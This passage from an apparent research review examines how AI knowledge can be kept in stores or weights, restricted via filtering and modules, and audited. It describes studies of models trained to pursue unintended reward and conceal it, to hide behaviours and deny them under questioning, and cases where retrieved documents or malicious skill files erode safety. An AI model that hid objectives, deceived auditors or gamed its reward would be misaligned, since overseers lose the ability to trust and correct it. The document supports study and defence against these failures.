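Incident databases are even less suitable for estimating rates. The AI Incident Database has one report on the Copilot logging flaw. *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, lists six news articles about the same flaw, so counting articles would measure press attention. The monitor's AI-written assessments are also inconsistent. The main one states that nobody has described a specific harm, while some of those attached to the articles state that harm occurred.

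A report can show that a failure is possible and sometimes how long it lasted. The email fault lasted at least from 21 January until Microsoft began distributing its fix about three weeks later. Office365ITPros puts the number of paid Copilot seats at 15 million, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many people had confidential emails in the affected folders and asked a question that retrieved one. To count cases of the logging flaw, an investigator would need the missing log entries.

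Operators and their customers can measure some of this. The hospital could run 300 lookups from a test account, each retrieving a known document, and compare them with the log. If every lookup had a complete entry, the hospital could be 95% confident that the log misses fewer than about 1% of lookups of that kind. It could also test its confidentiality labels by asking about documents that the assistant should refuse to use. But the tests have to cover every place where documents are kept and every way of asking for them. For example, a customer who tested Copilot in January 2026 with 300 confidential emails in the inbox would probably have found no fault.

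## Access control inside the weights

Developers can restrict the knowledge in a model's weights by controlling which text the model trains on, or which weights are updated on that text. Advocates of the knowledge store say that weights don't allow such restriction, but several teams have used these methods to train models that lack knowledge of a whole subject, or that let the operator switch a subject off for some users.

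### Leaving text out of training

The simplest method is to remove a subject from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with facts about viruses and laboratory techniques, a fairly harmless proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. A filter searched every document for suspicious terms. The stricter version discarded any document with two or more, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

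Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about the proxy facts and about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects.

Someone who has the weights can try to teach a filtered model the subject it missed. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned their models (trained them further) for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers about that subject. They describe the filtered models as resistant to this attack. However, every model's score rose, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, one of the organisations behind the work, though the filtered models stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, a method that suppresses knowledge after training, failed after a small amount of the same fine-tuning.

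O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not a lot, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good text to train on. The papers and test questions the researchers used had cost their creators more than $200,000.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of documents to train models that knew biology but not medicine. In one version, the model still sees the medical words but gets no training signal from predicting them, which is how an LMLM treats looked-up values. In the other, a placeholder also replaces the words. With placeholders, a 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a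 30-fold reduction in compute. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

Filtering depends on labels, and inexpensive labels are often wrong. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) points out that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, fewer than half of the documents it flags are hazardous. Filtering also produces a single model with a fixed set of knowledge. To give nurses a model with pharmacology knowledge and visitors a model without it, the hospital's supplier would have to pretrain two models.

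### Extra neurons for each subject

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method intended to get the effect of several filtered models from one training run. The company AE Studio developed it with Anthropic and published it in July 2026. GRAM builds on *Gradient Routing* (2024), which directed what a 0.7-billion-parameter model learned from 20 virology-related tokens into 80 units in each of eight layers.

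Each layer of a language model contains a large block of neurons that seems to hold much of its factual knowledge. GRAM adds to this block.

1. Before training, the developers add a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer for each sensitive subject.
2. When the model trains on general text, its shared weights learn as usual. Now and then the software also switches on a random module, so that the model's general ability won't depend on which modules are present.
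3. When the model trains on virology text, it uses the shared weights and the virology module together to predict the next token. The module learns every time. The shared weights learn only some of the time, and the other modules are off.
4. When someone uses the model, the operator keeps the modules that the person may have and leaves out the rest.

With four sensitive subjects, the output of the block is

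*C*(*h*) + *m*₁*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + *m*₃*E*₃(*h*) + *m*₄*E*₄(*h*),

where *h* is the input, *C* is the shared block, each *E* is a module, and each *m* is 1 if the operator has switched that module on and 0 if not. This differs from telling a model to refuse. A clever prompt can't persuade the model to use neurons that the software has left out of the calculation, although it can still draw on anything the shared weights have learned.

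Roland and colleagues score their models by compute ratio. They measure a model's loss on some kind of text and find the point in training at which a standard model, trained on everything, had reached the same loss. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts the text as well as the standard model did 60% of the way through its training. It does not mean the model has 60% of the knowledge, because a model learns most of its general grammar and vocabulary early.

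The first test used two million children's stories and treated four topics as sensitive. The researchers compared GRAM with separately filtered models and with MaxEnt, a method for unlearning after training. They also tested LoRA, which trains a small add-on for each topic on top of a filtered model.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
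| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

In this test, GRAM removed a topic about as well as filtering did. Its ratio for the removed topic was 0.77, and a model that had never seen the topic scored 0.78. Both ratios look like failures because children's stories are alike enough that a model can predict stories about aliens fairly well from stories about other things. The test therefore doesn't show that either method leaves a model without knowledge of the topic.

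### Four dual-use subjects

The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters. They trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module had 49 million weights, so the four modules together made the model about a quarter larger. The shared weights learned from half the batches of sensitive text.

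GRAM again nearly matched filtering on both the kept and the removed subjects, and it stayed close to the standard model on general text. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, one with none of the subjects and one for each subject. GRAM needed only one run, which used the same total computing as the standard model. LoRA did about as well as GRAM here, which suggests that the main benefit comes from keeping sensitive knowledge in separate weights, whichever method is used.

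GRAM did better than LoRA when the operator wanted several subjects at once. With all four modules on, the model predicted virology text as well as with the virology module alone, whereas combining four LoRA add-ons made performance worse. Four modules allow 16 configurations, and filtering would need a separate training run for each. The researchers mainly compared one module with all four, so the claim about pairs and triples is largely an extrapolation. In the children's stories, GRAM could also handle 20 topics, with slightly weaker removal.

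GRAM also outperformed filtering and LoRA when the researchers hid half of the labels and trained 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled text as general text, so the shared weights learned whatever it contained. GRAM let all the modules learn from it. After removal, GRAM's compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text.

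The permission checks on a store have no equivalent of this. But GRAM's labels were missing at random. A real classifier might consistently miss one kind of virology paper, leaving the module fewer labelled examples of that kind to specialise in.

### How strong is the evidence for GRAM?

Roland and colleagues tested whether removed knowledge would come back by fine-tuning each 800-million-parameter model on about half a million tokens from the missing subject. GRAM and filtering held up about equally well, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. The attack was small compared with the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which used about 600 times as much text. Shilov and colleagues, who worked on an earlier version of the method, kept fine-tuning until the removed knowledge had fully returned. Their 254-million-parameter model, which had lost its biology knowledge, needed 92 million tokens of biology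 text to catch up with an unfiltered model. Filtered models needed 85 to 92 million, and a model that had unlearned biology after training needed 13 million. Removal of this kind therefore slows relearning but doesn't stop someone who has enough text.

Roland and colleagues also trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM followed filtering closely throughout, and the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. There are some reasons for caution:

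- The ratio compares each model with a standard model of the same size. In absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues note in a blog post, the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.
- Resistance to fine-tuning improved partly because the attack stayed the same size. Half a million tokens is about a fifth of the virology text that the smallest model would have trained on, but only about 0.2% for the largest.
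- At 2 and 5 billion parameters there was one run of each model. At 5 billion, GRAM did unexpectedly well on the subject it kept, which the researchers attribute to a change in their training procedure.

All these results measure how well a model predicts text. They don't show whether a model without its virology module could still answer questions about viruses or help someone plan an experiment. The researchers also did not train their models to follow instructions, as developers do with every commercial chatbot, and they don't know whether such training would strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic states in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not applied GRAM to any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

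Some knowledge may also be impossible to separate. Making a vaccine requires much of the same virology as making a weapon, so many legitimate users would need a module that contained all of it.

### From subjects to single articles

The hospital wants to hide one dose without hiding the rest of pharmacology. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) come closest to doing this inside a model's weights in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles as a separate source. Each layer has 500 shared neurons that are always on and 8,000 others. When the model trains on an article, the article's title determines which 100 of the 8,000 are on.

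During training, facts divide between the shared neurons and each article's own 100 neurons without anyone labeling them. Every article updates the shared neurons, so a fact that appears only once tends to be overwritten there. The article's own neurons suffer much less interference and learn the fact first, which leaves little error for the shared neurons to correct. Facts that many articles repeat end up in the shared neurons.

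When the researchers switched off an article's neurons and used those of the most similar article instead, the model lost most facts found only in the first article and kept those found elsewhere. The result closely matched a model trained without the article. NPO, the unlearning method from the TOFU tests, damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate. In a second experiment, they removed the Harry Potter books. When fine-tuned on part of the books' text, the model learned no faster than one that had never seen them. When they used NPO to remove the books, fewer than 10 fine-tuning steps undid the removal.

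This allows finer control than GRAM, but over whole articles rather than individual facts. Gentamicin doses appear in many medical texts, so they would probably be stored in the shared neurons, which no switch controls.

Permanent deletion is also difficult. Each neuron in the pool serves about 75,000 articles. Setting one article's 100 neurons to zero would barely affect any other article, but about 55 deletions would remove half the pool. An operator with many deletion requests would have to keep the neurons and stop using each deleted article's combination of them. If the weights were public, anyone who knew an article's title could then work out its combination and switch it back on.

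The design brings logging a little closer. In the main test, the researchers supplied the right article's neurons for each question. A working assistant would have to choose them itself, much as a RAG system searches for a passage, and its operator could log the choice. The log would give the article's title, but nobody could read what the model took from those neurons. Ghosal and colleagues also suggest comparing answers with an article's neurons on and off to see what the article contributed, but they have not yet shown that this attribution is reliable.

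### Withdrawing data and limiting computation

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) gives control to data owners. Each owner starts with the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters and stays frozen, and trains an additional part, called an expert, on private text. The owners then share the experts but not the text. The combined model has 37 billion parameters and uses four of its eight experts for each token. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model.

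An owner can withdraw their text by having the expert trained on it removed. Removing the expert trained on news made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on other tasks. Removal is complete by design because no other part of the model trained on that owner's text, but it depends on everyone who has a copy of the expert deleting it. While the expert is in use, some of its training text can leak. Given the opening words of 10,000 mathematics documents, the combined model reproduced 0.7% of them almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen them.

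Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, apply another of the principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, least privilege, which gives each user only the access that a task requires. They restrict how much of the model's computation a request may use. They rewrite the large tables of weights as sums of simpler pieces,

*W*(*g*) = *b*₁*a*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*_g*a*_g,

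and the operator sets *g*, the number of pieces in use. One part of the system collects information about the request, a second chooses *g*, and a third applies it. Unlike GRAM, this works on a model that somebody has already trained, after some further training.

On bracket-matching puzzles, lowering *g* made a one-billion-parameter model fail the hardest problems first. In a smaller model, Rauba and colleagues found settings for particular layers that reduced scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, with little effect on other subjects. They warn that users may be able to recover what the settings suppress through clever prompting or fine-tuning. They also argue that the method makes access decisions explicit and auditable, though an auditor could see the value of *g* for each request but not what knowledge it had allowed. Some of their rules raise *g* step by step while the model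 is uncertain. This keeps the average *g* low but requires running the model more than once on hard questions. Used as a security rule, it would give the most access to whoever asked the hardest questions.

### A filtered model that can search

A model can still use a fact that filtering has removed from its weights if the fact appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on the proxy subject. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored near chance. With the right abstract in the prompt, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked once the researchers also fine-tuned the models.

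EleutherAI proposes training a model without dual-use knowledge, putting that knowledge in a database, and opening the database only to trusted users. The approach applies externalisation to a whole subject, and it suits an operator who controls everything the model reads. Unlike ordinary RAG, it keeps the facts out of the weights. It also doesn't require anyone to mark every fact in the training text.

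Open web search can bypass access controls on the store. Suppose a hospital had a model with no pharmacology in its weights and a store with flawless permission checks. If a visitor's assistant could also search the web, it would find a published dose of gentamicin and give it to the visitor. Restricting the store would still protect patient records, which aren't on the web. To restrict information that others have published, the operator would also have to restrict the search, and a list of banned sites does that poorly.

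O'Brien and colleagues argue that in such cases the model adds little, since the person could have run the search without it. Rauba and colleagues see a danger in the model's ability to explain existing information step by step to people who could not have understood the original. The first argument is convincing for a drug dose, but the second seems stronger for a long laboratory procedure. The experiment partly supports the second argument, since its questions were meant to be hard for non-experts without the abstract. However, the model always received the right passage, which a real search would sometimes miss.

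### Store, modules and filtering compared

| | Knowledge store | Removable modules | Filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit that the operator can restrict | One entry, for one person | A subject chosen before training, for one person; a single article in Ghosal and colleagues' design | A subject, for everyone who uses that model |
| Readability | People can read and correct entries | People can read the training text but not the module | People can read the training text but not the weights |
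| Logging of use | Which entries came back | Which modules were on | Nothing to record, because the knowledge is absent |
| Robustness once the weights are public | The operator can keep the store private, but facts in the weights are exposed | Close to filtering if the developer deletes the module first; none if the module is included | Slows relearning, but enough text can reverse it |
| Cost | Running the store and labelling entries; special pretraining to keep facts out of the weights | One training run, labelled training text and a larger model | Under 1% extra computing for one model, but a full training run for each further version |

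Access to knowledge in the weights can therefore be restricted too. For a broad hazard such as virology, modules or filtering may well be the better choice, because a store can't restrict what the weights already hold. The store's advantage is with small pieces of information that can change. A hospital with a pharmacology module could switch it on for nurses and off for visitors, and its log would record that staff account 2207 had access to the module at 14:02, but not which dose the model had used. If the module had learned 50 mg per kg instead of 5, the pharmacist would have no entry to correct.

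## Skills and values that the store does not hold

Suppose the model's weights hold no drug facts, every entry in the hospital's store is correct, and the log records every lookup. A nurse asks how much gentamicin to give a 72 kg patient each day. The model retrieves GEN-07, multiplies 5 mg by 72, answers 360 mg and asks the nurse to confirm the patient's weight. The log shows where the 5 mg came from. It doesn't show how the model learned to multiply, or why it checks a weight instead of assuming it's right. The model learned both in training, and the store has no entry for either.

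### Where a model learns its skills

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to trace such skills to their sources. The researchers used influence functions to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their effect on the answers of two Cohere Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line through two points.

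For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents often contained the answer. For reasoning questions, they contained it twice for the smaller model and never for the larger, even though the answers to many of the steps were somewhere in the 5 million documents. The influential documents instead showed how to do the calculation. One was a JavaScript function for the equation of a line, and another was a multiple-choice question about the slope formula, (*y*₂ − *y*₁) / (*x*₂ − *x*₁). Documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others, even when the numbers differed, whereas the influential documents for factual questions were mostly different for each question.

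This fits the idea that the models had learned a method, which works even for pairs of points that no document mentions. But the 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so they may not have included the most important ones for reasoning. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the pattern mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. The study also left out the fine-tuning data.

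The retraining tests by Sindlinger and colleagues leave further doubt because they covered only facts and grammatical patterns, not methods of reasoning. The researchers also note that estimating the effect of removing one document at a time can miss the combined effect of a group. A model presumably learns arithmetic from very many documents, so an auditor who removed any one of them would see almost no change.

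Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the difference between memory and reasoning in a model's weights. They split weight matrices into simpler components and estimated how sharply the training loss, averaged over many texts, would rise if each component changed. Components that the model uses for many texts have a large effect on this average, while one that helps it recite a single passage has hardly any. The researchers removed the components with the least effect from three layers of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and tested what it could still do.

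| Task | Share of the original score kept |
| --- | --- |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The result is encouraging for externalisation, since a model can lose much of what it has memorised and still reason and read a supplied text. The reasoning, however, remains in the weights. The edit also removed facts unevenly. The model kept most of the common ones, but its accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

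The edit impaired the model's arithmetic more than its answers to factual questions. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised sums or used a narrow mechanism for calculating them. Either way, a developer who tried to remove everything that looks like memory from the hospital's model might also damage its ability to multiply 5 by 72, although a calculator would fix that problem.

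Skills can also develop from training data that contains no facts. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes training models on abstract, structured data before ordinary text, which improved how well they later learned from language, code and mathematics. Moving every name and date into a store would leave such skills in the model.

### Retrieving help with reasoning

A store might still supply some of the reasoning, which a log would then record, but the first results were poor. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) tested kNN-LMs, in which stored tokens help to choose the next word. One store was built from general text and another from about 3,900 mathematics textbooks. With the textbook store, Llama 2 predicted mathematical text better (its perplexity fell from 7.9 to 7.2), but its score on school word problems fell from 14.8% to 13.5%.

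One question asked for an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and made a guest appearance in *Twin Peaks*. The search found actors from *Stargate SG-1* but did not combine that condition with the second one. The researchers then ensured that the retrieved tokens always included the right answer. Llama 3's accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, rose from 25% to only 50%.

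Geng and colleagues take this as evidence of a limit on how well kNN-LMs can reason, but part of the failure probably comes from the way a kNN-LM mixes its sources. Accuracy was even lower, at 46%, on Natural Questions, where one fact is usually enough to answer a question. The right answer was one of up to 2,048 retrieved tokens, and the network's own prediction could also outweigh it.

RAG gives the model whole passages, which it can compare and combine. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, argued that earlier RAG systems had failed on reasoning tests because their stores were too narrow or contained too much poor text. They built a store of 380 billion words from filtered web pages, textbooks, papers, code and forums, and removed passages that closely matched the test questions. With this store, an 8-billion-parameter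 Llama model improved from 39.8% to 53.1% on MMLU Pro, a test covering 14 academic and professional subjects, and from 46.9% to 55.9% on competition mathematics.

The gain did not carry over to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) gave the same store to Qwen3-32B, and the model's average score on six tests of mathematics, science and coding fell from 63% to 51%. They suspected that such models need advice on what to do next more than background facts.

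They therefore built a store of methods. They split published solutions written by other models into smaller questions and wrote a general procedure of about 200 tokens for each question, which produced 32 million entries. While a model is thinking, the software inserts the start of a sentence about searching for a similar, more basic problem. The model completes the sentence with a query, and the software adds the retrieved procedure to the model's thinking as a hint.

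Averaged over three models and the six tests, accuracy rose from 50% to 58%. Some of this gain came from a separate step that generates eight answers and keeps those with the shortest reasoning. That step alone raised accuracy to about 53%, so the procedures added roughly five points. This is an advance for auditors because people can read both the query and the procedure. However, the models solved half of the problems without the store, and they needed skill from their weights to apply a general procedure to a new problem.

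### Harmless entries and harmful skills

Reviewers usually check a store for dangerous entries, so they may miss a harmful capability that combines harmless ones. Suppose a dishonest employee asks the hospital's assistant to draft a letter telling patients that a payment has failed and that they must confirm their bank details. The assistant retrieves the clinic calendar, the standard letter template and a page explaining the hospital's bills, all of which staff need every day. The harm comes from the model's ability to turn these entries into a letter that patients will believe, which is the same ability it uses to write the hospital's genuine letters.

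A removal test would confirm that the template contributed, since the letter would look less official without it. But the hospital can't delete the template. A reviewer might still catch the employee through the log, because it records the request as well as the entries. If the employee split the request into several innocent-looking ones, the reviewer would have to notice the pattern across them.

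Reviewing one entry at a time amounts to giving each entry a risk score and examining those above some threshold. The harm in this example depends on the combination of three entries and on the model's skill. If each entry is harmless by itself, no threshold will identify the combination. Skill also changes whenever the hospital installs a better model, so a store that passed review last year can become more dangerous without anyone editing an entry.

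Searching the training data for a model's skills works no better than searching the store. Models learn to find the slope of a line from ordinary mathematics pages, and they presumably learn to write convincingly from equally ordinary pages.

### Auditing a model for hidden objectives

A model's values, meaning what its behaviour consistently favours, are even harder to find in a store. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could discover them by other means. They trained a model to pursue high scores from its training process in unintended ways, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that access to the weights and training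 data led to success, while the team that could only send the model messages failed.

The game is good evidence that a determined team can uncover a hidden objective, but it involved only one model and one objective. Training data also differs from a retrieval log because it can show what shaped a model's habits, while the log shows what the model read after training.

Anthropic later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit as often as needed. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that the company used these agents to test Claude Opus 4 before releasing it.

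Sheshadri and colleagues extended the idea to 56 models. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached. Most of these behaviours would leave no trace in a store. At first, many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to deny it. They wanted auditors to face models more like one that hides its aims.

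The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could talk to each model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses. A run counted as successful if any guess was right.

| What the auditor could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and a helper model that writes varied raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, and a helper that has the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
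| Conversation, and a helper that supplies the opening words of answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, and a change to the model's internal values meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questions rarely exposed this behaviour, but having the model write the user's part of a conversation did. It invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the auditor to compare how the model treated staff from different companies. The auditor identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

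Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model to show the behaviour. When a model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. When it had learned from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was 22%, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. The auditor was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours implanted by short, narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually.

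A retrieval log could have helped with a few of the 14. One model invented references when people asked for sources on AI safety. In a RAG system, the log would have shown that it was citing documents it had never received. The log also records who is asking, so an auditor could have compared how the model answered similar questions from Anthropic's staff and from other users. For the model that favoured Russia, a log would show which policy documents it had read, but the bias would be in how it used them.

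Tools that read a model's internal values did worse than the best conversational tools in this benchmark, which seems to conflict with the result of the Anthropic game. How much internal access helps probably depends on the task. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to detect lies in the replies of four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output improved detection greatly, and access to deeper layers added little. On kinds of lie missing from the training examples, more access did not always help. Judging whether one reply is a lie is also a much narrower task than working out what a model might be hiding.

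Goyal and colleagues suggest measuring the value of logs in the same way, by varying what an auditor receives and recording how often the audit succeeds. Running that experiment on AuditBench-style models connected to a store would show how much a retrieval log raises the success rate.

### Traits that pass through training

Reading the training data may not reveal a model's traits either. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then trained a "student" model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", even though its training data contained only numbers.

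Cloud and colleagues attributed this to teacher and student starting from the same weights, in which case learning to imitate the teacher's output on any subject would pull the student's weights towards the teacher's. Later work disagrees about the cause. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that traits could pass between models with different starting weights, training text, sizes and architectures. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to the use of LoRA add-ons. That explanation is hard to check for OpenAI's models, where the original work also found the effect, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites two studies that found the effect brittle, so it is unclear how often it matters outside the laboratory.

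The explanation based on shared weights applies only to training. A RAG model does not change its weights when it reads a list of numbers, so this mechanism gives no reason to expect it to pick up a love of cats from the list. The risk would return if the hospital later used its store or its logged answers to train a new model. An AI system might have written many of those texts, and a pharmacist who had checked every dose in them could not tell what else the new model would learn from them.

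A second effect of training, called emergent misalignment, is easier to produce deliberately. In 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues found that teaching a model one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven, since a model may give alarming answers to some questions and normal answers to others. They used the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would get bad answers. An auditor who asks only a few questions could easily miss the problem.

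Emergent misalignment can also start from text in the prompt, unlike the transfer of traits through numbers. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that harmful answers in the prompt made susceptible models misbehave more widely when the prompt presented them as behaviour to continue. The same kind of content did not have this broad effect when it was presented as evidence to consult. Most RAG templates present passages as evidence, which should reduce the risk. A system that retrieves its own past conversations as examples to follow would be at greater risk. An auditor needs the final prompt to tell these cases apart, because a list of retrieved entries doesn't show how the template introduced them.

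### Writing skills and rules down

Developers can put some skills in readable files. An agent, an AI system that can take actions such as running programs, can load a "skill", which is a folder with instructions in a file called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) lists Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI among the coding agents that support these files. The hospital could write a skill for calculating doses, with the formula, the rounding rule and a step for checking the patient's weight. A pharmacist could review it, and the log could record each time the agent loaded it. NEOMYCIN did something similar in the 1980s by writing out MYCIN's hidden strategy as separate rules.

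The number of public skills has grown faster than anyone could review them. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites a study that found about 15,000 in one marketplace, another that found 73,000 there a month later, and a count of 238,180 across several sources by March 2026. Estimates of how many are unsafe vary widely because researchers look for different things:

- *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study that checked the behaviour of 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630.
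- *Context Matters* (2026) cites a review of 3,984 skills in which 13.4% had a critical security flaw, and another of 31,132 in which 26.1% had some vulnerability.

A vulnerable skill need not be malicious. Its writer may simply have handled a password carelessly.

Reading a skill's instructions also doesn't reliably show what the skill will do. *SkillProbe* (2026) points out that the scanner used by ClawHub, a large public registry, can't verify whether a skill's description matches what its scripts do. The scanner also can't detect risks that arise only when an agent uses several skills together, which resemble the risks from store entries that are harmless on their own but not in combination. *Beyond Maliciousness* adds that a skill runs with access to whatever files, network connections and passwords the agent can already use, and that most of this access is not declared anywhere a user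 could check before installing the skill.

Many agents also keep memory files of notes for later sessions. These are readable too, but the agent writes them itself, so a bad note can alter its behaviour long after the conversation that produced it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recommends that users confirm each change to an agent's memory and that the software record it in a log that reveals tampering. It advises organisations to treat skills like any other software they install, reviewing them before installation and checking them whenever their contents change.

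Values can go into the store as written rules. The hospital might add an entry, POL-03, telling the assistant never to give a dose without asking about kidney disease. Staff could debate the wording and correct it the same day, and the log would show that the model had received the rule, but not whether it had obeyed. MYCIN's inference engine applied its rules exactly as written, but a language model has to learn to follow instructions, and its training determines what it does when two of them conflict. Even the best system in Klisura and colleagues' tests of role permissions did not always enforce its written policy.

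### Safe documents and unsafe answers

Retrieved text can also weaken the effect of a model's safety training. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, once without documents and once with five paragraphs from Wikipedia. In the main version with documents, they told the models to answer only from the paragraphs. Another AI model judged whether each answer was unsafe. Eight of the 11 models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with the documents. Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

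The documents were mostly harmless. In 94.7% of cases, none of the five paragraphs contained a harmful answer to the question. The table shows how often some of the models gave unsafe answers.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

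Unsafe documents made unsafe answers much more likely, which is a good reason to review a store. But unsafe documents were so rare that 82% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers followed safe documents, so even a perfect review would not have prevented most unsafe answers.

Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use. For example, it turned a document about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on using GPS to escape a pursuit. In other cases, it added knowledge from its weights despite the instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that refusals don't carry over because being asked to summarise sources is unlike the situations in which developers train models to refuse. A single document was enough to change a model's behaviour, and adding more tended to make the behaviour worse.

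These models date from 2023 and 2024, and Claude's low figures show that the effect can be small. The hospital still can't rely on a safety test of the model alone. Llama 3 8B would have looked almost perfectly safe in such a test, and Wikipedia would have looked safe in a review of the store. The hospital has to test the model and the store together, using its own prompt template.

### Which questions a log can answer

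A retrieval log records what the model received. Finding out what the model would do in other circumstances requires experiments, although a good log makes some of them easier to run.

| Question | What the log can show | What to test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which skill file or policy did the model read? | The entry and its text, if the log keeps them | Nothing further |
| Did it cite a document it never received? | Yes, by comparing the citations with the entries | Nothing further |
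| Did it follow the policy it read? | Whether the answer is consistent with the policy | Change or remove the policy and run the same prompt again |
| Does it treat some users differently? | Only if different users happened to ask similar questions | Ask the same question under different identities |
| Would it help with a harmful request that nobody has made yet? | No | Make the request, with and without retrieved documents |
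| Did new training change its behaviour on other subjects? | Only when the model version changed | Ask a wide range of questions before and after the update |
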